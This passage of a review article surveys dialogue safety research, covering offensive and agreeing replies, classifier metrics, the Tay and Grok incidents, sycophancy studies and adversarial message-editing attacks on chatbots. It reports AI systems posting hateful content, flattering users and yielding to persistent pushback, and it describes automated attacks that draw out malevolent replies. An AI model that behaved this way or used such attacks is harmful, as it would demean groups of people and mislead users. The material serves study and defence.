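# Adversarial robustness, offensive replies and factual accuracy in dialogue systems

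## What dialogue safety covers and the terms it uses

A dialogue system is a program that replies to a person in conversation. Some dialogue systems have a task to finish, such as technical support, and their builders can check whether they finished it. Others talk about whatever the user brings up. Researchers call these chit-chat models and used them in most of the basic experiments on safe conversation, between 2016 and 2022. The assistants that companies now build on large language models have replaced them and do both jobs. Dialogue safety is the study of how a system's replies can harm people and what its builders can do about it. The most obvious harm is an insult, but a system can also do harm by agreeing with a bigot or telling a patient something false about a medicine.

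An *offensive reply* insults, demeans or threatens a person or group, either in its own words or by agreeing with an earlier statement. An *adversarial input* is a message, or a series of messages, chosen to make a system fail. *Adversarial robustness* is how well a system keeps behaving acceptably when it receives such inputs. A claim of robustness means little without knowing which inputs were tested, because a system that responds acceptably to single rude messages may still fail when a user keeps trying for twenty turns.

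### How a system produces a reply

The standard text dialogue system was once a chain of separate modules. One interpreted the user's message, another tracked the state of the conversation, and two more chose a response and put it into words. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, describe the "end-to-end" design that much of the research favoured by then, in which a single model generates the reply from the conversation history.

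A model of this kind builds its reply one word at a time. Given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary (in practice, to word fragments called tokens) as the next word. Suppose a user writes "My boss ignored my idea again." The model might give "That" a probability of 0.3, "Sorry" 0.2 and some insult 0.001. A procedure called decoding picks one word and adds it to the reply. The model then computes fresh probabilities for the word after it, and so on until the choice falls on a marker that ends the reply. If c is the conversation and w₁ … wₙ are the words of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

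P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word. Beam search extends several partial replies at once and returns the one with the highest product of word probabilities it has found. Sampling draws each word at random in proportion to its probability. This makes conversation livelier, but it also means that offensive replies with a combined probability of one in a thousand will appear about a hundred times in a hundred thousand replies.

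The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and at each step an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. For chit-chat models, much of that text was ordinary public conversation. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) names Twitter, the forum site Reddit and film subtitles as examples. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller set of examples that the builders have picked, such as conversations that display a particular skill. Both steps train the model to predict what people wrote, and neither separates kind continuations from cruel ones unless the builders pick the fine-tuning examples with harm in mind. Researchers mostly scored these systems on how human or engaging they seemed, and Dinan and colleagues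 point out that none of the usual evaluation methods directly took safety into account.

### Classifiers, precision and recall

A classifier is a model that sorts messages into classes. A safety classifier has two, safe and unsafe. It typically gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and flags it as unsafe when the score passes a threshold.

Take 1,000 messages of which 100 are unsafe, and a classifier that flags 120. Of those 120 flags, 80 are right and 40 fall on harmless messages; the other 20 unsafe messages slip through. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80/120, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags, here 80/100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

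F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

These measures are useful because accuracy alone can make a bad classifier look good. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 900 of the 1,000 messages, but its recall would be zero. F1's weakness is that it gives precision and recall equal weight, while a builder may care much more about missed threats than false alarms, or the reverse.

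Precision also depends on how common unsafe messages are. Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that 5 to 30% of what users write to conversational systems is abusive. The example classifier, which catches 80% of unsafe messages and wrongly flags 40 in every 900 safe ones, would have a precision of about 49% at 5% abuse and about 89% at 30%. Two published precision figures are therefore hard to compare unless the test sets had a similar share of unsafe messages.

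### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a flippant 19-year-old, on Twitter. Microsoft meant Tay to learn from the people who talked to it, and some of them soon got it to post racist, sexist and sexual messages. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch, when it had sent more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the bot.

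That explanation covers only part of what happened. In many of the worst cases, users had told Tay to repeat their words. But when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) reports that Tay made a remark about rape after the reporter did little more than doubt that it could summarise an encyclopedia entry. Henderson and colleagues trace the slurs to the content Tay had learned from, which fits the way such models work.

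MIT Technology Review reports that the AI commentator Azeem Azhar thought Microsoft should have given Tay a filter from the start, so that it refused certain words or answered them with a stock phrase. Tay did have prepared answers on a few subjects, including the killing of Eric Garner by New York police in 2014. A list like this protects only against the subjects on it, and users found others.

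Tay became the standard example in the field. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) used it to study how people see a bot's personality and actions. Miller and colleagues (2017) concluded from Tay that some people will want a public system to fail, and that its designers have to plan for them. *SafetyKit* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022), a set of tests for chit-chat models, cites this analysis in explaining why it includes deliberate attacks. Even so, Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2017 that dialogue researchers and developers rarely discussed safety and ethics.

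### Three ways for a reply to do harm

Tay gave more than one kind of bad reply, and in 2021 Dinan and colleagues proposed names for three ways a conversational system can do harm.

In the *instigator effect*, the system itself produces harmful content. One example is a tweet in which Tay said that it hated feminists and that they should burn in hell.

In the *yea-sayer effect*, the system agrees with harmful content from the user, or answers it badly. Dinan and colleagues also call this the ELIZA effect, after Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which used simple pattern matching to turn users' phrases into replies. When researchers told Zo, Microsoft's successor to Tay, that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo replied "Heck women" with a sad face.

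In the *impostor effect*, the system gives unsafe advice in a situation where errors can injure someone. For example, when a user asked a voice assistant about drinking alcohol while on a strong painkiller, it set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the user took this as permission to drink until then.

The distinction matters when choosing remedies. Cleaner training data can make a model less likely to introduce harmful content itself. It does less to prevent the other two effects, because a model trained only on polite text may still fail to recognize that a message is hateful or that the user is in danger. Dinan and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Cercas Curry and Rieser in which a model trained on filtered data was less offensive but still responded inappropriately to abuse.

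In 2022 Dinan and colleagues redefined the impostor effect as a system giving false impressions of its nature or capabilities, so the term now also covers a bot that lets people believe it is human. They grouped this pretence with unsafe advice because users tend to give more credence to information from a more human-like chatbot, which makes bad advice more dangerous. But a system can have either fault without the other. The 2021 definition, unsafe advice in situations where a mistake can injure someone, is easier to apply.

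### Why the words alone do not settle it

The reply "I agree with you!" is harmless by itself, but after a hateful remark it is an endorsement. Dinan and colleagues hold that the yea-sayer and impostor effects are peculiar to conversation because the harm lies in how the reply fits what came before. Advice depends on context in the same way. "Yes, that's fine" is a good answer to a question about having a second cup of tea, but it could be fatal if the question is about taking a second dose of medication.

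Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, turned this into a definition. A reply is unsafe at the *utterance level* if it would be unsafe in any conversation, such as a threat to punch women. It is *context-sensitive* if it looks safe alone but is unsafe given the message before it. Their example is "I think so" in answer to a claim that all black people are violent. A classifier that sees only the reply has to give "I think so" the same label every time, so it must be wrong either here or after a harmless question about the weather. More training cannot fix this unless the classifier also receives the earlier message as input.

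Sun and colleagues distinguish six kinds of context-sensitive harm. Three affect the user directly: offending the user with sarcasm or by cursing back, ignoring signs that the user is at risk, and giving expert advice, mostly medical, without being qualified. The other three affect other people: agreeing with toxic remarks, expressing biased opinions about a group, and taking sides on a sensitive topic that the user has raised. Agreeing with toxic remarks is the same as the yea-sayer effect, and unqualified advice falls under the impostor effect. Biased opinions are harder to classify. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a user mentions an upcoming flight over Cape Verde, and the bot bets that the people there are pretty lazy. The user said nothing harmful, so the bot is the instigator, but the reader needs the user's message to know whom "the people there" insults. The instigator effect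 can therefore depend on context too, and the line Dinan and colleagues draw between it and the other two effects is less clear than it looks.

### What the early surveys grouped together, and what "safe" means

Henderson and colleagues' 2017 paper, which they call an initial survey, covers six subjects: bias, adversarial examples, privacy, safety, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and reproducibility. They define bias as prejudice for or against a person, group, idea or thing, particularly when someone expresses it unfairly. They define safe behaviour as behaviour that has no offensive or harmful effect on the people in the conversation. They treat bias and safety as separate subjects, although a biased reply would usually be unsafe by their definition. In 2021, Dinan and colleagues instead counted offensive stereotypes as a safety problem. Their scheme excludes privacy leaks and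 systems that work worse for some groups of users.

The meaning of "adversarial" has also shifted. The word came from image recognition, where an adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, too slightly for a human to notice, so that a model mistakes a cat for a dog. Henderson and colleagues saw that the idea does not fully carry over to dialogue, because a change to a sentence is almost always visible and a conversation has no single right reply against which to count errors. They instead used misspellings and paraphrases that should not have changed the reply but did. Later work on dialogue safety mostly uses the word for a person's attempts to goad the system into an unsafe reply. The broad definition, an input that someone has chosen to make a system fail, covers both.

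Researchers have not settled on a definition of "safe". Dinan and colleagues use *offensive* as an umbrella term for toxicity, hate speech and abusive language. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) lists hate speech, cyberbullying, profanity and malicious intent among the labels that practitioners often use interchangeably, though they may refer to different things. People also disagree about whether particular replies are safe. Dinan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that read out a news article saying Santa Claus is "definitely dead", which is harmless to adults but not to a small child. They add that what counts as safe language differs between cultures and individuals and changes over time. Sun and colleagues left sensitive topics out of their dataset because the definition varies so much by region, culture and individual.

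The people who label the data disagree too. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, note that ratings of a conversation may vary with the rater's cultural background, age, knowledge and experience. Even judging whether a reply agrees with the message before it is hard. In one project that Dinan and colleagues cite, annotators marking replies as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This matters for every precision and recall figure in the field, because a flag counts as correct only if it matches the label annotators gave.

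Henderson and colleagues thought an absolute guarantee of safety impractical or impossible, because it would require a complete understanding of what safety in dialogue is. They suggested a conditional guarantee instead, which involves training a model to recognise unsafe replies, then putting an upper bound on the probability that the dialogue system produces a reply the model would classify as unsafe. This guarantee can only be as reliable as the model's classifications. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own tests, which can reveal particular errors but cannot prove that there are none.

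Assistants built on large language models have added new concerns to dialogue safety, while the older ones remain. With a chit-chat model, the main worry was what it might say to someone. An assistant also carries out instructions and answers factual questions, so people also worry about what a user might do with its help and whether its answers are true. *Dialogue Systems Engineering* (2025), a survey, counts incorrect information as a safety matter alongside harmful content. It also calls prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that the model reads, a critical issue. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a test of language models over conversations of several turns, covers threats to public security and leaks of personal or company data. It also separates "ethics" (threats to physical safety and mental well-being, such as self-harm) from "morality" (breaches of social and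 professional norms, such as advice on fraud), on the grounds that preventing them takes different measures.

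## Where offensive replies come from

Dialogue systems often give offensive replies even when nobody is trying to provoke them. They learn to talk from human writing, which includes a good deal of abuse and agreement with abuse. A company's instructions to an assistant can also lead to such replies.

### Offensive language in the training data

Henderson and colleagues measured how much offensive material common training sets contained. They ran a classifier for hate speech and offensive language over Twitter conversations, political discussions on Reddit, film dialogue and technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. They then trained two chit-chat models, HRED and VHRED, on the Twitter data and ran the same classifier over the models' replies.

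| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Reddit politics | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Film dialogue | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Ubuntu support | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| HRED, beam search | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| VHRED, beam search | 0.06% | 0.48% |
| HRED, sampling | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| VHRED, sampling | 0.47% | 3.60% |

When the models sampled their words at random, they used offensive language about as often as the Twitter users they had learned from. With beam search, the same models used it 7 to 19 times less often, probably because the most likely reply to a tweet is usually bland.

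These rates depend on the classifier's accuracy. It labeled "killing a process", an ordinary phrase in computing, as hate speech, so Henderson and colleagues had to correct the Ubuntu figures. It also detected only offensive wording, so it missed replies that were offensive because of what they agreed with.

### Agreement learned from people

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted those replies using ToxiChat, a dataset they built from 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. They chose half of the threads at random and the other half because a classifier had judged the last comment offensive. They then generated one reply to each thread with DialoGPT, a chit-chat model trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and another with GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020. Five crowdworkers read each thread and marked every comment as offensive or safe, and as agreeing with, disagreeing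 with or neutral towards each earlier comment. The researchers counted a comment as offensive, or as agreeing, if at least two of the five said so.

Reddit users agreed with the comment in 42% of their replies to offensive comments, compared with 13% of their replies to safe ones. An automated analysis of 5 million more threads also found that users were about three times as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. DialoGPT and GPT-3 had learned a weaker form of this tendency and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment.

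Baheti and colleagues suggest that this happens because Reddit users may hesitate to reply to an offensive comment unless they agree with it. Suppose 100 people read such a comment and 10 of them agree. If half of those 10 reply, and a tenth of the other 90 do, the comment gets 5 replies in agreement and 9 others. Then 36% of the replies agree with the comment, although only 10% of the readers did. A model trained on the thread gets no data about the readers who didn't reply. Baheti and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require finding out what those readers thought. But a model that imitates the replies will learn to agree with offensive comments regardless of why people wrote the replies.

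Most of the models' offensive replies were offensive in their own words. GPT-3 gave 389 offensive replies in 2,000, and DialoGPT gave 179. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of the Reddit users'.

Pairs of workers gave the same stance label 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22. Most replies are neutral, so two workers who mark nearly everything neutral will often agree even if they judge the hard cases differently. For the models' replies alone, alpha was 0.18, the low figure that Dinan and colleagues cite. The workers agreed more on offensiveness, with an alpha of 0.42. Agreement was low partly because the models did not always make sense, and the workers found about 25% of DialoGPT's replies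 and 12.5% of GPT-3's implausible. Combining five workers' labels helped a good deal. The combined labels matched an in-house annotator's careful labels for 40 threads with an F1 of 0.91 for offensiveness and 0.94 for stance.

Baheti and colleagues also trained classifiers on ToxiChat. The best one reached an F1 of 0.71 on offensive comments overall, but only 0.49 on DialoGPT's replies. Stance was harder to classify, with an average F1 of 0.53 over the three labels and 0.35 for "agree". People can agree with a comment without repeating any of its words, or disagree by asking "Oh really?"

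Finally, they tried to reduce this behavior by fine-tuning DialoGPT on replies that their classifiers had marked as both safe and neutral. People then judged its replies to 250 offensive threads. The share of replies that agreed fell 19%, from 21.2% to 17.2%, and the share that were offensive fell 29%, from 26.0% to 18.4%. The drop in agreement amounts to ten replies, which could easily be chance.

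Fine-tuning DialoGPT on safe replies without regard to stance reduced its offensive replies from 29.6% to 16.0%, by the classifiers' count, but raised its agreement with offensive comments from 13.8% to 18.4%. Human judges who compared four models found BlenderBot, a Facebook model fine-tuned on polite conversations, the least offensive but also the most likely to agree with offensive comments. It agreed with 26% of them, often with an opening like "I know right?" Sun and colleagues likewise found BlenderBot the safest of three models overall but poor at avoiding agreement with toxic remarks. They suspect this comes from its training in empathy, which would mean that making a model kinder in general can also make it more likely to agree with bigots.

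### Replies that offend only in context

Sun and colleagues built DiaSafety, a dataset of context-sensitive replies. Its roughly 11,500 pairs of a message and a reply come from Reddit, existing datasets and the output of chit-chat models. Filters and human annotators removed replies that were unsafe on their own. The dataset covers five of their six kinds of context-sensitive harm, leaving out opinions on sensitive topics. They trained classifiers on it, once with both message and reply as input and once with the reply alone.

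| Kind of harm | Example | F1 with the message | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offending the user | Answering "You are totally a troll" with "Aren't you?" | 85% | 63% |
| Ignoring risk | Calling suicide a good option when a user asks about it | 77% | 59% |
| Unqualified expertise | Telling a user what blood in the urine means | 95% | 91% |
| Agreeing with toxic remarks | Joining a user in applauding violence | 95% | 81% |
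| Biased opinion | Calling the people of a place the user mentions lazy | 66% | 49% |

Seeing the message helped classifiers least with medical advice, because they can often recognise such advice from words in the reply, such as the name of a medicine. Biased opinions were still hard to detect even with the message. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the wide variety of social groups, each with few examples in the data.

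Existing detectors did badly. Google's Perspective API, which scores the toxicity of a text, and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, both averaged an F1 of about 40% when given only the reply. Random labelling would have scored 51%, and the detectors did worse because they labelled nearly every reply safe. Adding the user's message raised their scores to 58% and 59%, but Sun and colleagues think this was because some messages contained toxic words. A detector that reacts to the user's words may also flag a reply that objects to them. Two classifiers built for dialogue scored 59% and 67%, while one trained on DiaSafety reached 86%.

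That last comparison is a little unfair to the older tools, because the best-scoring detector was trained on examples from the same collection as the test. The dataset also leaves out the plainly offensive replies that the older tools are good at catching. The low scores therefore reflect the kinds of replies these tools tend to miss, and are a poor guide to how often they fail across a normal mix of conversations. Those kinds include agreement with offensive comments, which the ToxiChat results suggest is fairly common.

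### Toxic replies to ordinary messages

A chatbot can reply offensively even when the user has said nothing offensive. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent comments from 4chan's politics board, /pol/, and from four Reddit forums to two chit-chat models. One was a small version of BlenderBot, and the other, TwitterBot, had been fine-tuned on tweets. They called a message toxic if the Perspective API scored it 0.5 or higher.

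BlenderBot gave toxic replies to about 7% of the non-toxic comments from /pol/ and 11% of the toxic ones. For TwitterBot, the figures were about 4% and 15%. Non-toxic comments still drew more of BlenderBot's toxic replies, because there were far more of them. Of all its exchanges, 5.21% were a non-toxic comment with a toxic reply, and 3.17% were a toxic comment with a toxic reply. Toxic replies to non-toxic comments were much rarer with Reddit comments, at between 0.45% and 1.46% of all exchanges, depending on the forum and the model.

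Many of the non-toxic comments that drew toxic replies concerned race, gender or politics, and many were questions. Si and colleagues counted these features only among these comments, so the count alone does not show how much of the pattern reflects how people generally write on /pol/. Some of the questions were very general. When someone asked what *The Simpsons* meant by something, BlenderBot answered that it was a joke and that it thought Jews were worse. Others counted as non-toxic only because their toxicity scores were below 0.5, such as "He is for us or for the Jews?", which scored 0.311.

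*SafetyKit*, a set of tests by Dinan and colleagues, compares replies to ordinary and hostile messages more directly. It sends a system 180 messages in each of four settings: polite small talk by crowdworkers, ordinary tweets, messages that annotators had marked unsafe, and conversations in which people tried to goad a bot. A list of offensive words, a safety classifier and the Perspective API then check the replies. Dinan and colleagues tested the language model GPT-2, DialoGPT, two sizes of BlenderBot, and Kuki, a chatbot that runs mostly on hand-written rules. The table gives the share of replies that at least one tool flagged.

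| Messages | BlenderBot, small | BlenderBot, large | DialoGPT | GPT-2 | Kuki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite small talk | 1% | 3% | 9% | 13% | 6% |
| Ordinary tweets | 17% | 15% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| Unsafe messages | 19% | 28% | 44% | 41% | 27% |
| Adversarial conversations | 19% | 23% | 19% | 36% | 9% |

BlenderBot did very well on polite small talk, the kind of conversation it had been fine-tuned on, but much worse on ordinary tweets. A builder who tested it only on polite messages would have overestimated its safety. Oddly, most of the systems did better on adversarial conversations than on plainly unsafe messages. Dinan and colleagues suggest that the models may not have understood the subtler provocations, or that the tools may have failed to detect the harm in the replies.

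The second is plausible, because the tools often disagreed. In every setting, all three flagged the same reply in at most 6% of cases. On 500 messages with human labels, the word list had a precision of 94% but a recall of only 7%. The safety classifier had the highest recall, at 49%, so it missed about half of the unsafe messages.

To test the yea-sayer effect, Dinan and colleagues used 510 statements that attach an insulting adjective to a group of people, such as "X are Y" or "I think X are Y". They tried four automatic methods of detecting whether a reply agreed with the statement. ToxiChat's stance classifier labelled 5% of the large BlenderBot's replies as agreeing, 22% of DialoGPT's and 40% of GPT-2's. These percentages are not very reliable, because when three of the researchers labelled 75 replies, the classifier's correlation with their judgements was only 0.30. A safety classifier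 that was given the whole exchange had the highest correlation, 0.61. It flagged 25% of BlenderBot's replies, 72% of DialoGPT's and 89% of GPT-2's as offensive in context.

More than half of DialoGPT's replies to these statements began with "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree. This is a stock phrase on Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down, which suggests that DialoGPT learned to agree there. Small changes in wording also made a large difference. Slightly rephrasing a statement could move the large BlenderBot from "I know, right?" to mild disagreement, so passing such a test once is weak evidence of how a system will respond to other wordings.

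### Sycophancy in assistants

Today's assistants rarely make an antisemitic remark in reply to a question about a cartoon, but they still agree with users too readily. Researchers call this tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs *sycophancy*. Much of it is only annoying or misleading, but it becomes a form of the yea-sayer effect when the user's belief or conduct is harmful.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that, across 11 leading models, assistants affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, including when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments, the 1,604 participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the sycophantic assistant again. This gives companies a commercial reason to leave sycophancy in place.

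Sycophancy may also come from how assistants are trained. After pretraining, builders usually fine-tune an assistant on examples of requests and good answers, a step called instruction tuning. They then often train it further on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. If people prefer flattery, this second step should teach flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on three open models whose builders had released a copy from each stage of training. Three tests checked whether each copy abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, sided with the user's opinions, and was too gentle with people who asked for personal advice.

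Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training. In all nine combinations of model and test, the instruction-tuned copy scored at least 92% as high as the copy that also had preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the opinion test, the models sided with the user 71 to 72% of the time right after pretraining and 80 to 92% after instruction tuning. Guessing between the test's two options would give about 50%.

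This fits the older finding that chit-chat models learned to agree from the text they imitated. Later training stages may also contribute. OLMo 3 rose from 80% on the opinion test after instruction tuning to 94% in its final version, mostly during a last round of training after the preference step. All three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial assistants may behave differently.

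Sycophancy is hard to measure partly because an assistant may agree with a user whose view it would have held anyway. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) therefore first asks a model to evaluate a Reddit post by someone else, then sends it the same post as if the user had written it. The posts include personal disputes and unpopular opinions. A shift towards the author in the second case is sycophancy, and emotional context makes it stronger.

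Assistants are also more likely to give way when a user persists. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including values, economic policy and matters of scientific consensus. The median sycophancy rate was 50% under direct questioning and 79% when the user kept arguing. Most models that seemed to have a position of their own ended up mirroring the user. Few of these topics involve prejudice, so the figures don't show that assistants give way to bigots equally often.

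### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler. At one point it called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Users can bring Grok into a public thread, so it reads and answers posts by people who may be arguing, joking or spreading hatred.

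xAI apologised a few days later. Its statement, which iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains, the problem lay in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an assistant receives before it reads any user's message.

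Willison (2025) reproduces a more detailed explanation from Grok's account. xAI had run experiments to find which lines of Grok's instructions were responsible, and identified three: to be blunt and not fear offending people who are politically correct; to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response"; and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. Together, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its other values and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, "including any hate speech".

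Here the yea-sayer effect came from an instruction, because the company told Grok to match the posts around it and some of those posts were hateful. But the line about offending people could have encouraged offensive replies even in a civil thread. The claim that the language model was not at fault is only partly convincing. The instructions contained no antisemitism, and Grok could match a hateful thread because its model was able to write that way and its training did not stop it. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please.

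*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) supports the idea that a short instruction can do this. It reports an experiment on another model, Mistral, which was told to agree with the user while other language models judged its replies. The instruction consistently made the replies more biased, and one judge flagged up to 90% of them as biased on gender and race. The plain instruction to agree increased bias more than versions that also gave the model a character to play.

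### How often assistants go along with prejudice

In normal use, openly toxic replies seem to be rare. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected more than a million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. Detoxify flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, as toxic. Three annotators read all of them and found that in most cases a user had either asked Grok to play a character or sworn at it and got a reply in the same style. Some of these replies would hardly count as offensive. In one, Grok translated a message of sympathy about heavy rain in Nepal into the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words, at a user's request.

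The true rate of offensive replies is almost certainly higher than the measured rate. Detoxify judged the replies by their wording, which is why it missed so much in DiaSafety. It also flagged no identity attacks, although the collection period included 8 July. One likely reason is that xAI was deleting posts at the time, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports. Migliarini and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because the worst replies may have disappeared before collection.

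Assistants do worse when tested on how they handle prejudiced material. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, held more than 25,000 chats with six assistants between August and October 2025. It graded how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist claims. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) gives Claude the top score, 80 out of 100. JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem* lists the others: ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. The exact scores depend on ADL's definition of antisemitism, which includes some hostility to Zionism, and people disagree about what counts. ADL also notes that the models change and that a new test could give different results.

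The form of the request made a large difference. The assistants did best on survey questions, where they only had to judge a claim, and worst when ADL asked them to summarise a document. In one test, researchers gave them an article denying the Holocaust and asked for a summary with talking points in its favour. In such summaries, some assistants argued for hateful theories without any warning or counterargument. An assistant that rejects a claim when asked about it directly may therefore still help a user argue for it. The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* (2026) describes later ADL research, which found that every chatbot tested was worse at recognising and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English.

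## Inputs designed to draw out offensive replies

Most of the rates given so far are averages over messages that researchers had collected. But someone who wants an offensive reply will look for a message that produces one, so a test of adversarial robustness has to concentrate on the messages most likely to do so.

### Robustness as a worst case

Most dialogue systems sample their replies, so the same message can get a safe reply once and an unsafe one the next time. Let p(x) be the probability of an unsafe reply to message x. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sending x many times and counting the unsafe replies. If A is the set of messages that an attacker may send, the worst-case risk is the highest of these probabilities:

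R(A) = max p(x), over all x in A

Adding messages to the set A can raise the risk R(A) but never lower it. A may contain every possible string, only fluent sentences, or only messages that real users type. A system could have a risk near 1 over all strings, because of some jumble of words that no user would ever send, but a tiny risk over real messages.

A successful attack puts a lower bound on the risk. If it finds a message with p(x) = 0.3, then R(A) is at least 0.3. A failed attack is much weaker evidence about the risk, because a better search might have found a message that draws out an offensive reply.

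Average scores also depend on which messages are used. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety report for an assistant that can also carry out tasks, gives a perfect score for hateful content on the standard test. On a harder set of prompts, the share of safe replies was 92.6% for non-violent hate and 80.3% for threatening harassment.

The number of attempts matters too. If a system receives n messages, the probability of at least one unsafe reply is

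1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

With a thousand messages that each have a p(x) of 0.001, this comes to 63%. Test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of messages, while companies' models answer billions a day, so a test can easily miss a failure that is bound to happen in use. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test. When they used 900 messages to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They studied requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, not insults. Their method assumes that later messages come from the same source as the test messages, which isn't true when an attacker learns from each failure.

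OpenAI now scores some of its tests by the model's worst response. In one such test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better on this test than OpenAI's earlier models.

The basic experiments, covered in the rest of this section, used chit-chat models that are now obsolete and much weaker than current assistants. Their failure rates are not estimates for current assistants, but the experiments are still useful for showing which kinds of input cause failures and which remedies hold up.

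### Small edits to ordinary messages

Henderson and colleagues tested whether a harmless change to a message changes the reply. For each of 20 sentences, they made 6 paraphrases and 1,000 misspelled versions, the latter by removing, replacing or inserting a character. They sent these to two versions of the VHRED model, one trained on Reddit discussions of politics and one on discussions of films. They measured how similar each altered message was to the original, and how similar the replies to those two messages were.

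| Model and edit | Messages, cosine (0–1) | Replies, cosine (0–1) | Messages, LSTM score (1–5) | Replies, LSTM score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, misspelling | 0.94 | 0.75 | 2.99 | 2.38 |
| Politics, paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.77 | 2.35 | 2.52 |
| Films, misspelling | 0.93 | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.06 |
| Films, paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.64 | 2.68 | 1.87 |

The cosine measure compares numerical representations of the words, and the LSTM score comes from a neural network that rates similarity of meaning. In nearly every case the replies differed more than the messages did. In one example, dropping a letter from a film's title changed the reply from calling the film hilarious to not finding it really funny. The exception is the politics model with paraphrases, where the replies were slightly more alike than the messages on the LSTM score. The test is hard to interpret without knowing how similar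 two unrelated replies would be. It measured changes in meaning, so it did not show that small edits make a model offensive.

In *Malevolence Attacks Against Pretrained Dialogue Models*, Ren, Li and colleagues trained a program to edit a user's message so that DialoGPT would give a "malevolent" reply, their term for offensive or objectionable content. The program had to keep the message fluent and close to the original, without making it more malevolent. The share of messages that drew a malevolent reply rose from 9.2% to 28.4%, not counting duplicate attacks. When the program could try up to 18 times per message, it succeeded with 94% of the messages.

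The edits made the messages ruder than the researchers intended. A classifier's average malevolence score for the messages rose by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the effect may have come from the added rudeness. Human judges found 63% of the edited messages consistent with the originals and 62% fluent. They judged 36% of the attacks successful, again leaving out duplicates.

Ren and colleagues also sent the edited messages to Alpaca and Vicuna, two larger chatbots built on the language model LLaMA. Malevolent replies rose from 10.4% to 14.6% for Alpaca and from 13.0% to 14.4% for Vicuna. These small increases do not show that the larger models were robust, because the program had been trained only against DialoGPT.

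### Searching for an input that works

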